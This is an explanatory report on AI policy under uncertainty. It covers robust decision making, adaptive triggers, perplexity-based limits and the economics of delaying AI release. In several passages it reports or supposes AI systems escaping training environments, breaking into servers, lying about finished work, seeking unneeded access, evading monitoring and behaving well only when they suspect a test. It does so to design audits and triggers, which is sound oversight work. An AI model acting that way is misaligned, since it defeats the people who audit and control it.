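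Analysts can test a plan against many futures with RAND's Robust Decision Making. They start with the plan instead of a forecast and ask what would have to be true for it to fail. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this running the analysis "backward".

### One plan in a thousand futures

The people with a stake in the decision begin by filling in four lists.

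| List | What goes in it | Examples from the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Things that affect the result but that the government does not control | How much the audits catch; whether developers abroad would follow a halt |
| Policy levers | Things the government can do | Audits, limits on what a system can reach, a halt |
| Relationships | How the first two lists combine to produce results, usually as a computer model | A formula for the score of each option |
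| Measures of success | The results people care about, and the line between success and failure | Regret of no more than 20 points |

A full study may vary a dozen or more uncertainties, but two are enough to show the steps. Take only the takeover future. Let *q* be the share of the expected protection that the audits deliver, from 0 to 1, so that conditions score 30*q*. Let *h* be the score of a halt, from 0 if developers abroad carry on regardless to 45 if they stop as well. Proceeding still scores 0. With the failure line at 20 points of regret, "allow on conditions" fails when

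*h* − 30*q* > 20.

A computer now draws 1,000 random pairs of *q* and *h*, and each pair counts as one simulated future. Suppose the plan fails in 240 of them. The analysts look for a short description that fits most of the failures, a step called scenario discovery. In this case they might try "*h* is above 30 and *q* is below 0.6". In words, developers abroad would largely have followed a halt, and the audits deliver less than 60% of what the government expected. Suppose 200 futures fit the description and the plan fails in 180 of those. Two ratios measure how good the description is:

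coverage = failures in the group / all failures = 180 / 240 = 75%

density = failures in the group / futures in the group = 180 / 200 = 90%

High coverage means the description includes most of the futures in which the plan fails. High density means the plan fails in most of the futures the description includes. The plan fails in only 60 of the 800 futures outside the group, or 7.5%.

Improving one ratio usually worsens the other. If the analysts narrow the description to values of *q* below one-third, the plan fails in every future that fits, so density rises to 100%, but coverage drops to about 46%. If they widen it to include every failure, it also includes nearly as many successes, and density falls to about 52%. No setting is correct, but ministers need a description short enough to remember and reliable enough to act on.

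The 240 failures do not mean that the plan has a 24% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the ranges and treated every value in them alike. Different ranges would give a different count. Regret is zero even when every option scores 0, so the analysts should also check each option against a fixed minimum score, as in robust satisficing.

Once the analysts know where the plan fails, they revise it and run it again. The stricter version of "allow on conditions", in which developers stop for a check after each step, scores up to 42 in a takeover and would fail in about 170 of the same futures. Another revision is to start with the original conditions and switch to a halt if the audits deliver less than 60%. If the switch always comes in time, and a late halt works as well as an early one, only about 20 failures remain. If officials notice too late in half of the futures where the audits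 fall short, about 130 remain. In the controlled-tool future, however, the switch would cut the score from 75 to 40 with no benefit.

The last step is to compare these versions and their costs. The ministers then choose one or ask the analysts to start again.

### A water plan in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency sells water wholesale in a part of Southern California where towns were quickly replacing farmland. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan.

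The analysts tested the plan against 200 futures that differed in climate, the agency's success at carrying out its projects, and economic and social conditions. The agency counted the plan as failing in a future if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan failed in about 120 of the 200.

Three of the six uncertain factors together caused the failures: rainfall was at least 10% lower, at least 3% less of it soaked through to the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than planners expected. If any one of these conditions was absent, the plan did reasonably well.

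The agency then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones. The simplest adaptive plan changed nothing at first. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had passed a set size. This cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30. The agency adopted a version that also expanded recycling and stored more water from wet years straight away, which reduced failures to 25. A fixed plan with every available improvement would have prevented almost all the failures but been much harder to carry out. The analysts lacked good cost data, so they ranked the plans by difficulty instead, and the final choice depended partly on judgement.

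Most of the improvement came from a promise to check and respond. The simulated agency always keeps that promise, but a real one might break it because of a tight budget or a new director. The 200 futures are also simulated, so the figures show only how the plan performs in a model. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) lists more extensive evaluation of this kind of decision support as one of the remaining tasks.

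The exercise's one result outside the computer was that local people who doubted climate change supported the new plan, because they could do so without agreeing on a forecast. The same approach could help a cabinet agree on a plan when it is divided over whether AI is a tool or a rival species.

### What carries over to AI

RAND has also used the method on a question where the main unknown was political rather than physical. That is closer to the case of AI, whose future depends on companies and governments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government guaranteed part of the insurance against terrorism, and in 2007 Congress debated whether renewing the guarantee would save or cost taxpayers money. The analysts varied 17 factors over thousands of runs. Two factors accounted for most of the difference in the results: the likelihood of a very large attack, and how much Congress would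 pay uninsured victims afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed that Congress would pay these victims nothing, and had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of payment, the guarantee saved money.

An adviser who takes for granted that developers abroad will ignore a halt is making the same kind of assumption. The assumption may be right, but the whole recommendation can depend on it, and a stress test reveals that dependence.

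Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies this thinking to the safety policies that AI companies publish. He finds them strong at controlling one company's decision to release a model and weak at everything that involves several organisations. For example, they have no agreed response to a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but then fails to improve itself, so that nobody can tell how dangerous it is. He suggests a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would file plans in advance for scenarios written by an independent panel. Each plan would include the threshold for acting, the actions to take and the resources set aside. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if its threshold was reached and it did nothing.

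The registry would need no simulation. Officials would learn from it, for instance, that two agencies each expect the other to order a cloud provider to shut down a rogue system. Lempert's 2025 paper on humanity's growing effect on the planet likewise treats modelling as one part of the work. It emphasises using several models, learning over time, and developing solutions with the people they affect. A government could do most of that for AI this year.

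The simulation is harder to transfer to AI. Water engineers can check a model of an aquifer against decades of measurements, but no comparable model of advanced AI exists, so every simulated future depends on how the modeller thinks of AI. In the example above, the audits work equally well however capable the system is, because the formula has no term for a system that learns to recognise an audit. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool would see no reason to add that term. Simulating a million futures would not reveal the omission, but it would make the result look more thorough than it was.

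Climate economists partly address this by varying the model as well as the numbers. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, assembled 100 models from published components for population and growth, climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. They worked out the best policy under each model, then tested each policy under all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years sooner than the policy that does best when every model counts equally.

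The gap arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much brought, on average, about four times the regret of emitting the same amount too little. The largest regrets came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. A critic could therefore object that minimax regret makes the result depend on the most alarming model. But when Rennels and colleagues ranked policies by average regret instead, the best policy also reached zero emissions by 2050.

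AI planners have no published components to draw on, but they could still write a simple model for each comparison. For example, capable agents might push too hard to complete their assigned tasks in one model, while organisations adopt AI slowly in another. If "allow on conditions" fails in the first and succeeds in the second, the ministers know which disagreement to spend their time on. For AI, a statement such as *h* − 30*q* > 20 is a much more useful result of a stress test than the count of 240, because it shows how good the audits have to be for a given response abroad.

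### What helps in every future and what depends on timing

Some measures need no stress test because they help in almost any future. In their 2026 RAND review of AI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues separate these from policies that make sense only if advanced AI arrives at a particular time. For a government, the first kind includes in-house technical experts, the means to evaluate AI systems and track their abilities, and forums where countries can coordinate. The second kind includes strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that advanced AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes that it is not.

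"Allow on conditions" combines an audit office, which the government will want whatever happens, with a rule that makes developers stop at set stages of the next training run. Whether to impose that rule depends on how soon the danger might come, so the rule needs a review date.

The review also matches each kind of policy to the evidence it should wait for. Security measures should respond to what a system has been shown to do in tests before anyone sells it, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait until jobs and wages change, provided the government has already built the programmes, which takes years. Support for research and training should stay steady regardless of forecasts.

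That last recommendation is the most open to dispute, because whether a policy is useful in every future depends on which futures are considered. Sarma and colleagues want the United States to keep its lead in AI, so steady support looks useful to them in every future. A minister who fears a misaligned takeover would reply that public money for AI development could bring that future closer.

People also disagree about how much to prepare for an early arrival of advanced AI. A government that does not prepare could face a catastrophe, while one that prepares unnecessarily has at least trained some experts. But this argument can justify almost any amount of spending, and it is easy to overlook the harm that preparing can do. Rules that large companies can afford to follow may shut out small ones, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues conclude that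 governments should prioritize measures that do reasonably well across many futures. They add that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these measures will not be ready in time, which they see as a reason to start the quickest ones now.

### Signposts, triggers and pathways

The water agency's five-yearly check belongs to a family of methods for making plans that can change. Warren Walker and colleagues described the basic parts in *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-making* (2001). A signpost is something officials watch to see whether a plan is still working, such as the gap between supply and demand. A trigger is the signpost value at which they act. Depending on the trigger, they make a small correction or reassess the whole plan because its assumptions no longer hold.

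Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues extended this in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013). For each measure, planners work out its tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop being good enough. They then draw a map like that of an underground railway, on which each line is a measure and each station is a place to change to another. The map also shows which later changes each measure rules out.

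London's flood defences are a well-known example. The Thames Barrier should protect the city for decades more, but the sea will eventually rise too high for it. Under the plan for the estuary, officials track sea level and other signposts, and they expect to choose a successor around 2040 so that it can be working by about 2070. The thirty years between those dates are the lead time, which is how long it takes to carry out a response after deciding on it. A trigger that fired only when water was already coming over the barrier would leave no time to build the replacement.

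In the running case, the pathway starts at "allow on conditions" and can lead to either "halt" or "proceed". "Halt" is no longer possible once a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, because no order can recall the copies. To keep that option open, a government must forbid publication for as long as it might need to halt.

Holden Karnofsky brought triggers of this kind to AI policy in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one example, *if* a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, *then* its developer must ensure that users cannot easily get that help, and must wait if the protection is not ready. People who disagree about whether such a model will arrive in one year or twenty can still agree on this commitment, since it requires little until the condition is met.

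The large AI companies have adopted versions of this idea. Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" categories, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha notes that all three have promised to hold a model back if the required safeguards are missing. He also points out that conditions can loosen safeguards, as in Anthropic's policy, which allows the company to lower its own if another company passes a threshold without them.

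### Should a trigger bind?

The argument for binding triggers is that people will find reasons to ignore any other kind. By the time a model crosses a dangerous threshold, its developer has spent heavily on it and a rival may be weeks behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading developers increasingly thought progress might soon need to slow, but that none could slow down alone without losing too much ground. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. If a trigger binds every company, no company falls behind the others by stopping.

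Vague thresholds can also make cooperation fail. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a climate disaster. When they do not know exactly where the disaster begins, each player becomes less confident that the others will pay, and contributions collapse even though the players want to cooperate and understand what is at stake.

Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that would automatically set off a strategic response. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their importance once they are crossed, and the right response depends on unforeseeable circumstances. As evidence, they note that policy did not change dramatically after AI passed professional examinations or beat tests meant to last for years.

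A supporter of binding triggers could cite the same history, since nobody had committed to act when those events occurred. The review also recommends softer triggers, which prompt a reassessment but leave the response open. Examples are AI that can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own and AI that does more than half of AI research.

The first example shows why a trigger needs precise wording. If METR's trend continues, the 50% time horizon will reach two working weeks by about March 2027. Two honest officials could disagree about whether that counts as completing a project of several weeks, because the trigger doesn't specify whether succeeding in half the attempts is enough or whether the work must include tasks without checkable answers. The review's description of current systems also became outdated quickly. Early in 2026 it described models as having limited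 ability to carry out complex security operations on their own, but in July models were breaking into other organisations' servers.

According to Mengesha, false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up. Companies resist precise triggers partly because vague ones leave them more discretion.

The government can make a limited, reversible response the default, such as a pause of some weeks, and let a named minister cancel it after considering the context and publishing the reasons for carrying on. This is a middle course between an automatic response and a mere reminder. A permanent halt is too large a step to base on one measurement and should follow only from a full review.

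### The argument over perplexity

OpenAI proposed limits of this kind for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. After one of its agents escaped from a training environment in September, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, which it says came at "a real competitive cost". The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or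 what would happen to a company that broke it.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If it gave the correct word the probability *p*, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. The average over a long text is the model's pretraining loss, so called because it measures the first stage of training, and

perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>.

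Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one-tenth has a perplexity of 10, the same as a random choice among ten equally likely words.

Perplexity has advantages as a signpost. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the single process of prediction, so progress in prediction is what to track. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that the measure has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also measure perplexity before later training teaches the model to act as an agent, which gives officials some warning.

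Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the effort, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but gives three reasons why a limit should not rest on loss alone.

Loss does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures, which use Anthropic's internal score of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

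Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing the training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to every word that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. An auditor would spot that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to catch, and sometimes it would be unclear whether a change was a trick.

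His remaining objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, where he sees a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, accept much of this and still support the limit. They think that neglecting later training makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could add further limits once they had a first one. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods during the slowdown, and that these would accumulate unused. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief, could then apply them all at once, and the sudden jump could erase some of the delay the limit had created.

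An estimate from open models suggests how much such a limit might slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among reasoning models anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as at the open frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the most advanced models behaved the same way under a limit, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over so directly, because companies facing a limit would put far more effort into later training.

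Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what the government fears, but they are harder to measure and give less warning. All of these numbers come from competing companies, and each company has a reason to prefer a measure that restricts its rivals more than itself.

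Perplexity is therefore better used to trigger an inspection than to decide its result. Developers have much less reason to distort the number if a low reading only leads to an earlier inspection. The decision to stop should depend on testing the finished system and the people who are supposed to monitor it.

### A trigger for the running case

In the stress test, "allow on conditions" tended to fail when the audits delivered less than 60% of the expected protection. Officials cannot observe this shortfall directly because they don't know what the auditors have missed, but they can test the auditors with planted faults. A separate team trains a different fault, such as lying about finished work or seeking access it does not need, into each of 50 copies of the system, and the auditors try to find them all.

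| Part | What the government writes down |
|---|---|
| Measure | How many of 50 planted faults the auditors find, without knowing what they are looking for |
| Threshold | Fewer than 35 |
| Owner | The head of the national AI testing institute, who has the legal power to order a pause |
| Response | Within a week, the developer stops training the system and may not release it. It may resume once the auditors have passed with a new set of faults. A minister can cancel the pause only by publishing the reasons |
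| Lead time | Four weeks: three to run the test and one to stop. The institute tests before each increase in scale and at least every three months |

The threshold is 35 out of 50, rather than 30 (60%), because luck affects the result. Auditors who find only 60% of such faults on average would still reach 35 about one time in ten. Auditors who find 80% on average would fall short about 3% of the time, which would delay a developer by a few weeks.

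The timetable is based on how quickly AI is improving. In the worst case, the audits become inadequate just after a test, and nearly four months pass before the developer stops. At the current rate, the length of the tasks AI systems can complete would slightly more than double in that time. With yearly tests, it would grow about twelvefold before the developer stopped. Developers should also have to report whenever a new model's pretraining loss falls below their previous best, to give the institute time to prepare.

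This trigger would be harder for a developer to game than a limit on perplexity, because the developer doesn't know which faults the team has planted. The developer also benefits from better audits, which let it resume sooner. But real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, and a system may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Some of the planted faults should therefore be ones that the system hides when it suspects a test.

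The trigger would not detect gradual fading, in which people lose their influence even though every system passes its audit. As signposts for that, officials could record how often staff overrule an AI system's recommendation, and have essential services practise working without AI for one day a year. If a hospital or tax office could no longer operate without AI for that day, the government would need to review the plan, even if the audit results were good.

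## Work out when waiting is worth its cost

The trigger above stops a developer for a few weeks at a time. Some of the government's advisers want a much longer wait, perhaps a year between finishing a system and releasing it, to find out whether it is safe. Others reply that patients, schools and businesses would lose a year of benefits. Both groups may be right, and economists have a method for weighing what people learn about safety against the benefits they lose by waiting.

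### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, examines when to develop a piece of wild land. It assumes that nobody can restore the land after development, and that nobody yet knows how much people will later value it as wilderness. If people will know more in a few years, leaving the land alone lets them choose either way then, a benefit that ordinary comparisons of average costs and benefits miss. Economists call this benefit option value, or sometimes quasi-option value. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

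Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory cannot get its money back if the price of its product then falls. Building now might be profitable on average, but the firm could do better by waiting to see the price and building only if it rises.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set the two theories side by side and found the same structure in both. If *B* is the benefit of a choice once the facts are known, and E stands for expected value,

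option value = E[max(*B*(act), *B*(refrain))] − max(E[*B*(act)], E[*B*(refrain)]).

The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts before choosing, and the second is the result for someone who must choose using only averages. The first is never smaller than the second, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them. This is true even without a dislike of risk, so a government that cares only about averages should still count option value.

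Waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime and the step they put off is hard to undo. If they could undo it freely, they could take it now and reverse it later. This result is less general when people can choose how far to go, instead of all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it still holds in many of these cases, but can fail if people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

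### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up values, that a developer has finished a system and nobody could recall it after release. It is worth 100 to the country if it is benign, which has a probability of 0.8, and −300 if it is harmful. Releasing it now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

If the government waits a year, a benign system will be worth only 90. During that year auditors test the system, and the government releases it only if it passes. If the test catches a share *c* of harmful systems and never rejects a benign one, waiting is worth

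0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 × (1 − *c*) = 12 + 60*c*.

Waiting a year is worth 72 points if the test is perfect. If the test catches half of harmful systems, waiting is worth 42, about twice the value of releasing now. If it catches none, waiting is worth 12, which is 8 points less than releasing now. Waiting is therefore better than releasing now only if the test catches more than 8/60 of harmful systems, or about 13%.

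That threshold is low because the harm is so large. If a harmful system were worth −100 instead of −300, the test would have to catch more than 40% of harmful systems. With the original values, a test that catches half of harmful systems isn't worth the wait if it also rejects more than about 31% of benign ones.

The same arithmetic shows when to stop waiting. Suppose each further year takes another 10 points off the benefit, and each year's test catches half of the harmful systems that earlier tests missed.

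| Years of waiting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 42 | 49 | 48.5 | 44.25 |

Waiting two years is best, because a third test would still catch some harmful systems, but not enough to make up for another year's lost benefits. If a harmful system that passes the first test would also pass the second, the government should stop testing after one year.

The option value of the perfect test is 72 − 12 = 60, the difference between waiting with a test and waiting without one. But being able to wait is worth only 72 − 20 = 52 to the government, because it could have got 20 by releasing the system at once. Fisher treats the two as equal, which is correct only if the government would have waited even if it expected to learn nothing. An adviser who tells ministers that waiting gains 60 points overstates the gain by the 8 points lost to a year's delay.

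### Does learning need deployment?

In the example, auditors learn about the system without releasing it. Economists who model AI disagree about whether people can learn enough this way, and this can lead them to give opposite advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each industry using it has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back in their numerical example. People learn about this risk only as time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one a little less likely, no matter how many industries have switched.

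This learning is slow. The example starts with a 20% probability that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without a disaster, the probability is about 13%, and after twenty it is about 8%. It is best to let the least dangerous industries switch first and the others follow gradually. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years when it improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%.

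In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's power, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Little is lost by waiting when the benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future (3.8% and 4% in the second case). If the damage is smaller than what the industry produces, faster progress speeds up adoption instead. The model doesn't work for a technology that grows faster than the discount rate, so it leaves out the more dramatic forecasts for AI.

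In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harm by using the technology, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it. Take the values +100 and −300 again, but for each of two periods, with the second counting 90% as much as the first. Suppose the probability of harm is 30% and the government can withdraw a harmful system after the first period. The first period has an expected loss of 20. But there is a 70% chance that people learn from use that the system is benign and keep it, so the second period adds 0.7 × 90 = 63. Deploying therefore has an expected value of 43, compared with zero for never deploying. Without learning, deployment would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below 25%, but learning from use raises that limit to about 39%.

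Gans works out how the chance to learn changes the best level of early adoption. An optimist here would adopt the technology even without that chance, and a pessimist would not.

| How people learn | If they can undo adoption | If they cannot undo adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| Through laboratory work or the passing of time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

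The two papers are easier to reconcile than their advice suggests. If the government has a probability *k* of being unable to withdraw a harmful system, the 43 points fall to 43 − 81*k*. If *k* is 50%, the value Acemoglu and Lensman use, only 2.5 points are left. The dispute is therefore mostly about two factual questions, which are where knowledge of harm comes from and how often people can reverse course.

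Those facts differ from one kind of harm to another. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for things that behave the same way outside, such as medicines and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response, as pupils may when AI can do their homework. Gradual fading, in which people slowly hand their decisions to AI, is a harm of the second kind, because no laboratory can reproduce ten years of office life. A misaligned takeover would also become visible through use, but nobody could then reverse it. So the adviser who wants to learn from use may be right about gradual fading, while the one who wants to test first may be right about a takeover.

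After laboratory tests for dangerous behaviour, the government could try to get both kinds of knowledge by allowing a small release, for example to a few hospitals for a year. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) supports a similar approach when a regulator does not know how people will learn and its best-informed advisers have reasons to hide what they know. In that case, the policy with the best worst-case result combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try new products within set limits, work similarly.

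### How much danger the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) leaves out learning and asks how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction each year it runs. As people grow richer, they value each further year of life more, so the gamble becomes less attractive. Jones finds that they should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). For an average American today, it is worth about six times.

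How soon people reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount of welfare. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not start. If the risk is 1% but extra money loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

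Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. In a second version, where people face a single risk at the start, the more cautious assumption about money implies that they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% even for unlimited wealth. If AI also doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%.

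Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts longer lives at the centre. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and counts only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once then increases life expectancy as long as the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

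(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

People may also be able to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. In Bostrom's simplest timing model,

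best delay = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)],

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 20%, it gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

Worthwhile delays are short when safety improves either very quickly or very slowly. If it improves quickly, the safety work is soon done. If it improves by only 5% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point, but about 2.5% of people die of other causes in that time.

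Bostrom adds a third account of learning, which needs neither long delay nor public use. He expects safety research to go fastest when the finished system exists for researchers to study but hasn't been fully released. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full release. He prefers a policy to a fixed end date for the pause, so that good test results shorten it and bad ones extend it.

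If Bostrom is right, ordering a halt before training begins would prevent the most useful research, while "allow on conditions" would permit it. But a system can do harm before its release. The incident with UK AISI's hacking exercise happened during a test, and one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a training environment. So the government would need strict containment during the pause. If it doubted that this would work, his argument for hurrying to that stage would be much weaker.

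These models also conflict on the effect of faster growth. In Jones's model, it makes people accept more danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, it makes them adopt the technology more slowly when the possible damage is large. Jones assumes the chance of extinction stays the same however powerful the technology becomes, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume the damage grows with the technology's power.

The deepest disagreement is over whose interests count. Bostrom leaves future generations out of this paper, though he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays made extinction less likely. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, unless AI also lengthens lives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent".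 Bostrom says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. It does show ministers who favour a long wait what people who are old or ill now would have to give up.

### When waiting does not pay

People don't necessarily learn anything during a delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In his scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the most advanced system would be 57 times more dangerous than a proposed monthly limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the rate Gan assumes, this would take just over 17 months with all of the developer's computing power. The deadline allows 30 months of development in total, so if research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the limit and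 the deadline.

How people use the pause therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. One proposal that Gan examines would stop work on stronger systems and use all the computing power to serve customers, leaving none for safety research. Another would move the computing power to safety research. Both kinds of pause temporarily remove the danger of training a stronger system, but people remain exposed to the systems already in use.

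A rival can also make waiting worse than releasing immediately. In the example of the finished system and the test that catches half of harmful systems, suppose a foreign developer releases a similar system during the year. The country then suffers the full harm if the system is harmful and gains only 50 if it is benign, which averages −20. Waiting is worth 42 if no rival does this, so it beats an immediate release only if the chance of such a rival is below about 35%. Gan cites estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, a leading country could wait months more easily than several years. A longer wait would need the rival's agreement, and Bostrom suggests a joint suspension of large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres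 are idle.

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. About 170,000 people die every day, and a cure that arrives next year will not help them. One generation of AI would save only some of those people, if any, but the deaths it could have prevented would be permanent. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits people forgo and the money they spend on a policy can be impossible to recover. A long halt might also break up research teams that would be hard to reassemble.

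Bostrom adds that a short pause might become a permanent ban. In the example, if a permanent ban meant the country never got the benefits, waiting with the same test would still be better than releasing now as long as the chance of a ban was below about 52%. If the test caught only 20% of harmful systems, that limit would be about 17%. Advisers who want to wait therefore have a reason to improve the tests and to say in advance what evidence would end the pause.

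A government's power to halt AI may not last. It can give orders to a few large developers today, but if computers become cheap enough, many people may be able to train dangerous systems at home. Hospitals and banks may come to depend on a system so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. If a pause comes too early and nothing seems to happen, the public may refuse a later one that would do more good. A government that plans to "proceed" now and "halt" later should check that it will still be able to halt, and one that plans to halt now should consider whether it could do so again.

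### Keeping humanity's options open

Some philosophers apply option value to the whole future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argued that because people may be deeply mistaken about what is valuable, they should try to preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. Extinction, a lasting tyranny or a takeover by misaligned AI would end that ability.

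The philosopher Toby Ord divided the idea into three stages in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards make irreversible choices. During the middle stage, which he calls the long reflection, ordinary life would go on and people could still make changes that later generations could undo.

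The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that stopping everyone from making irreversible changes for so long would probably take a powerful world government. Such a government might be hard to remove, so trying to keep every option open could close off an important one. Ord's supporters can reply that rules covering only a few decisions would need less power, but those decisions would have to include advanced AI, which is one of the hardest to police.

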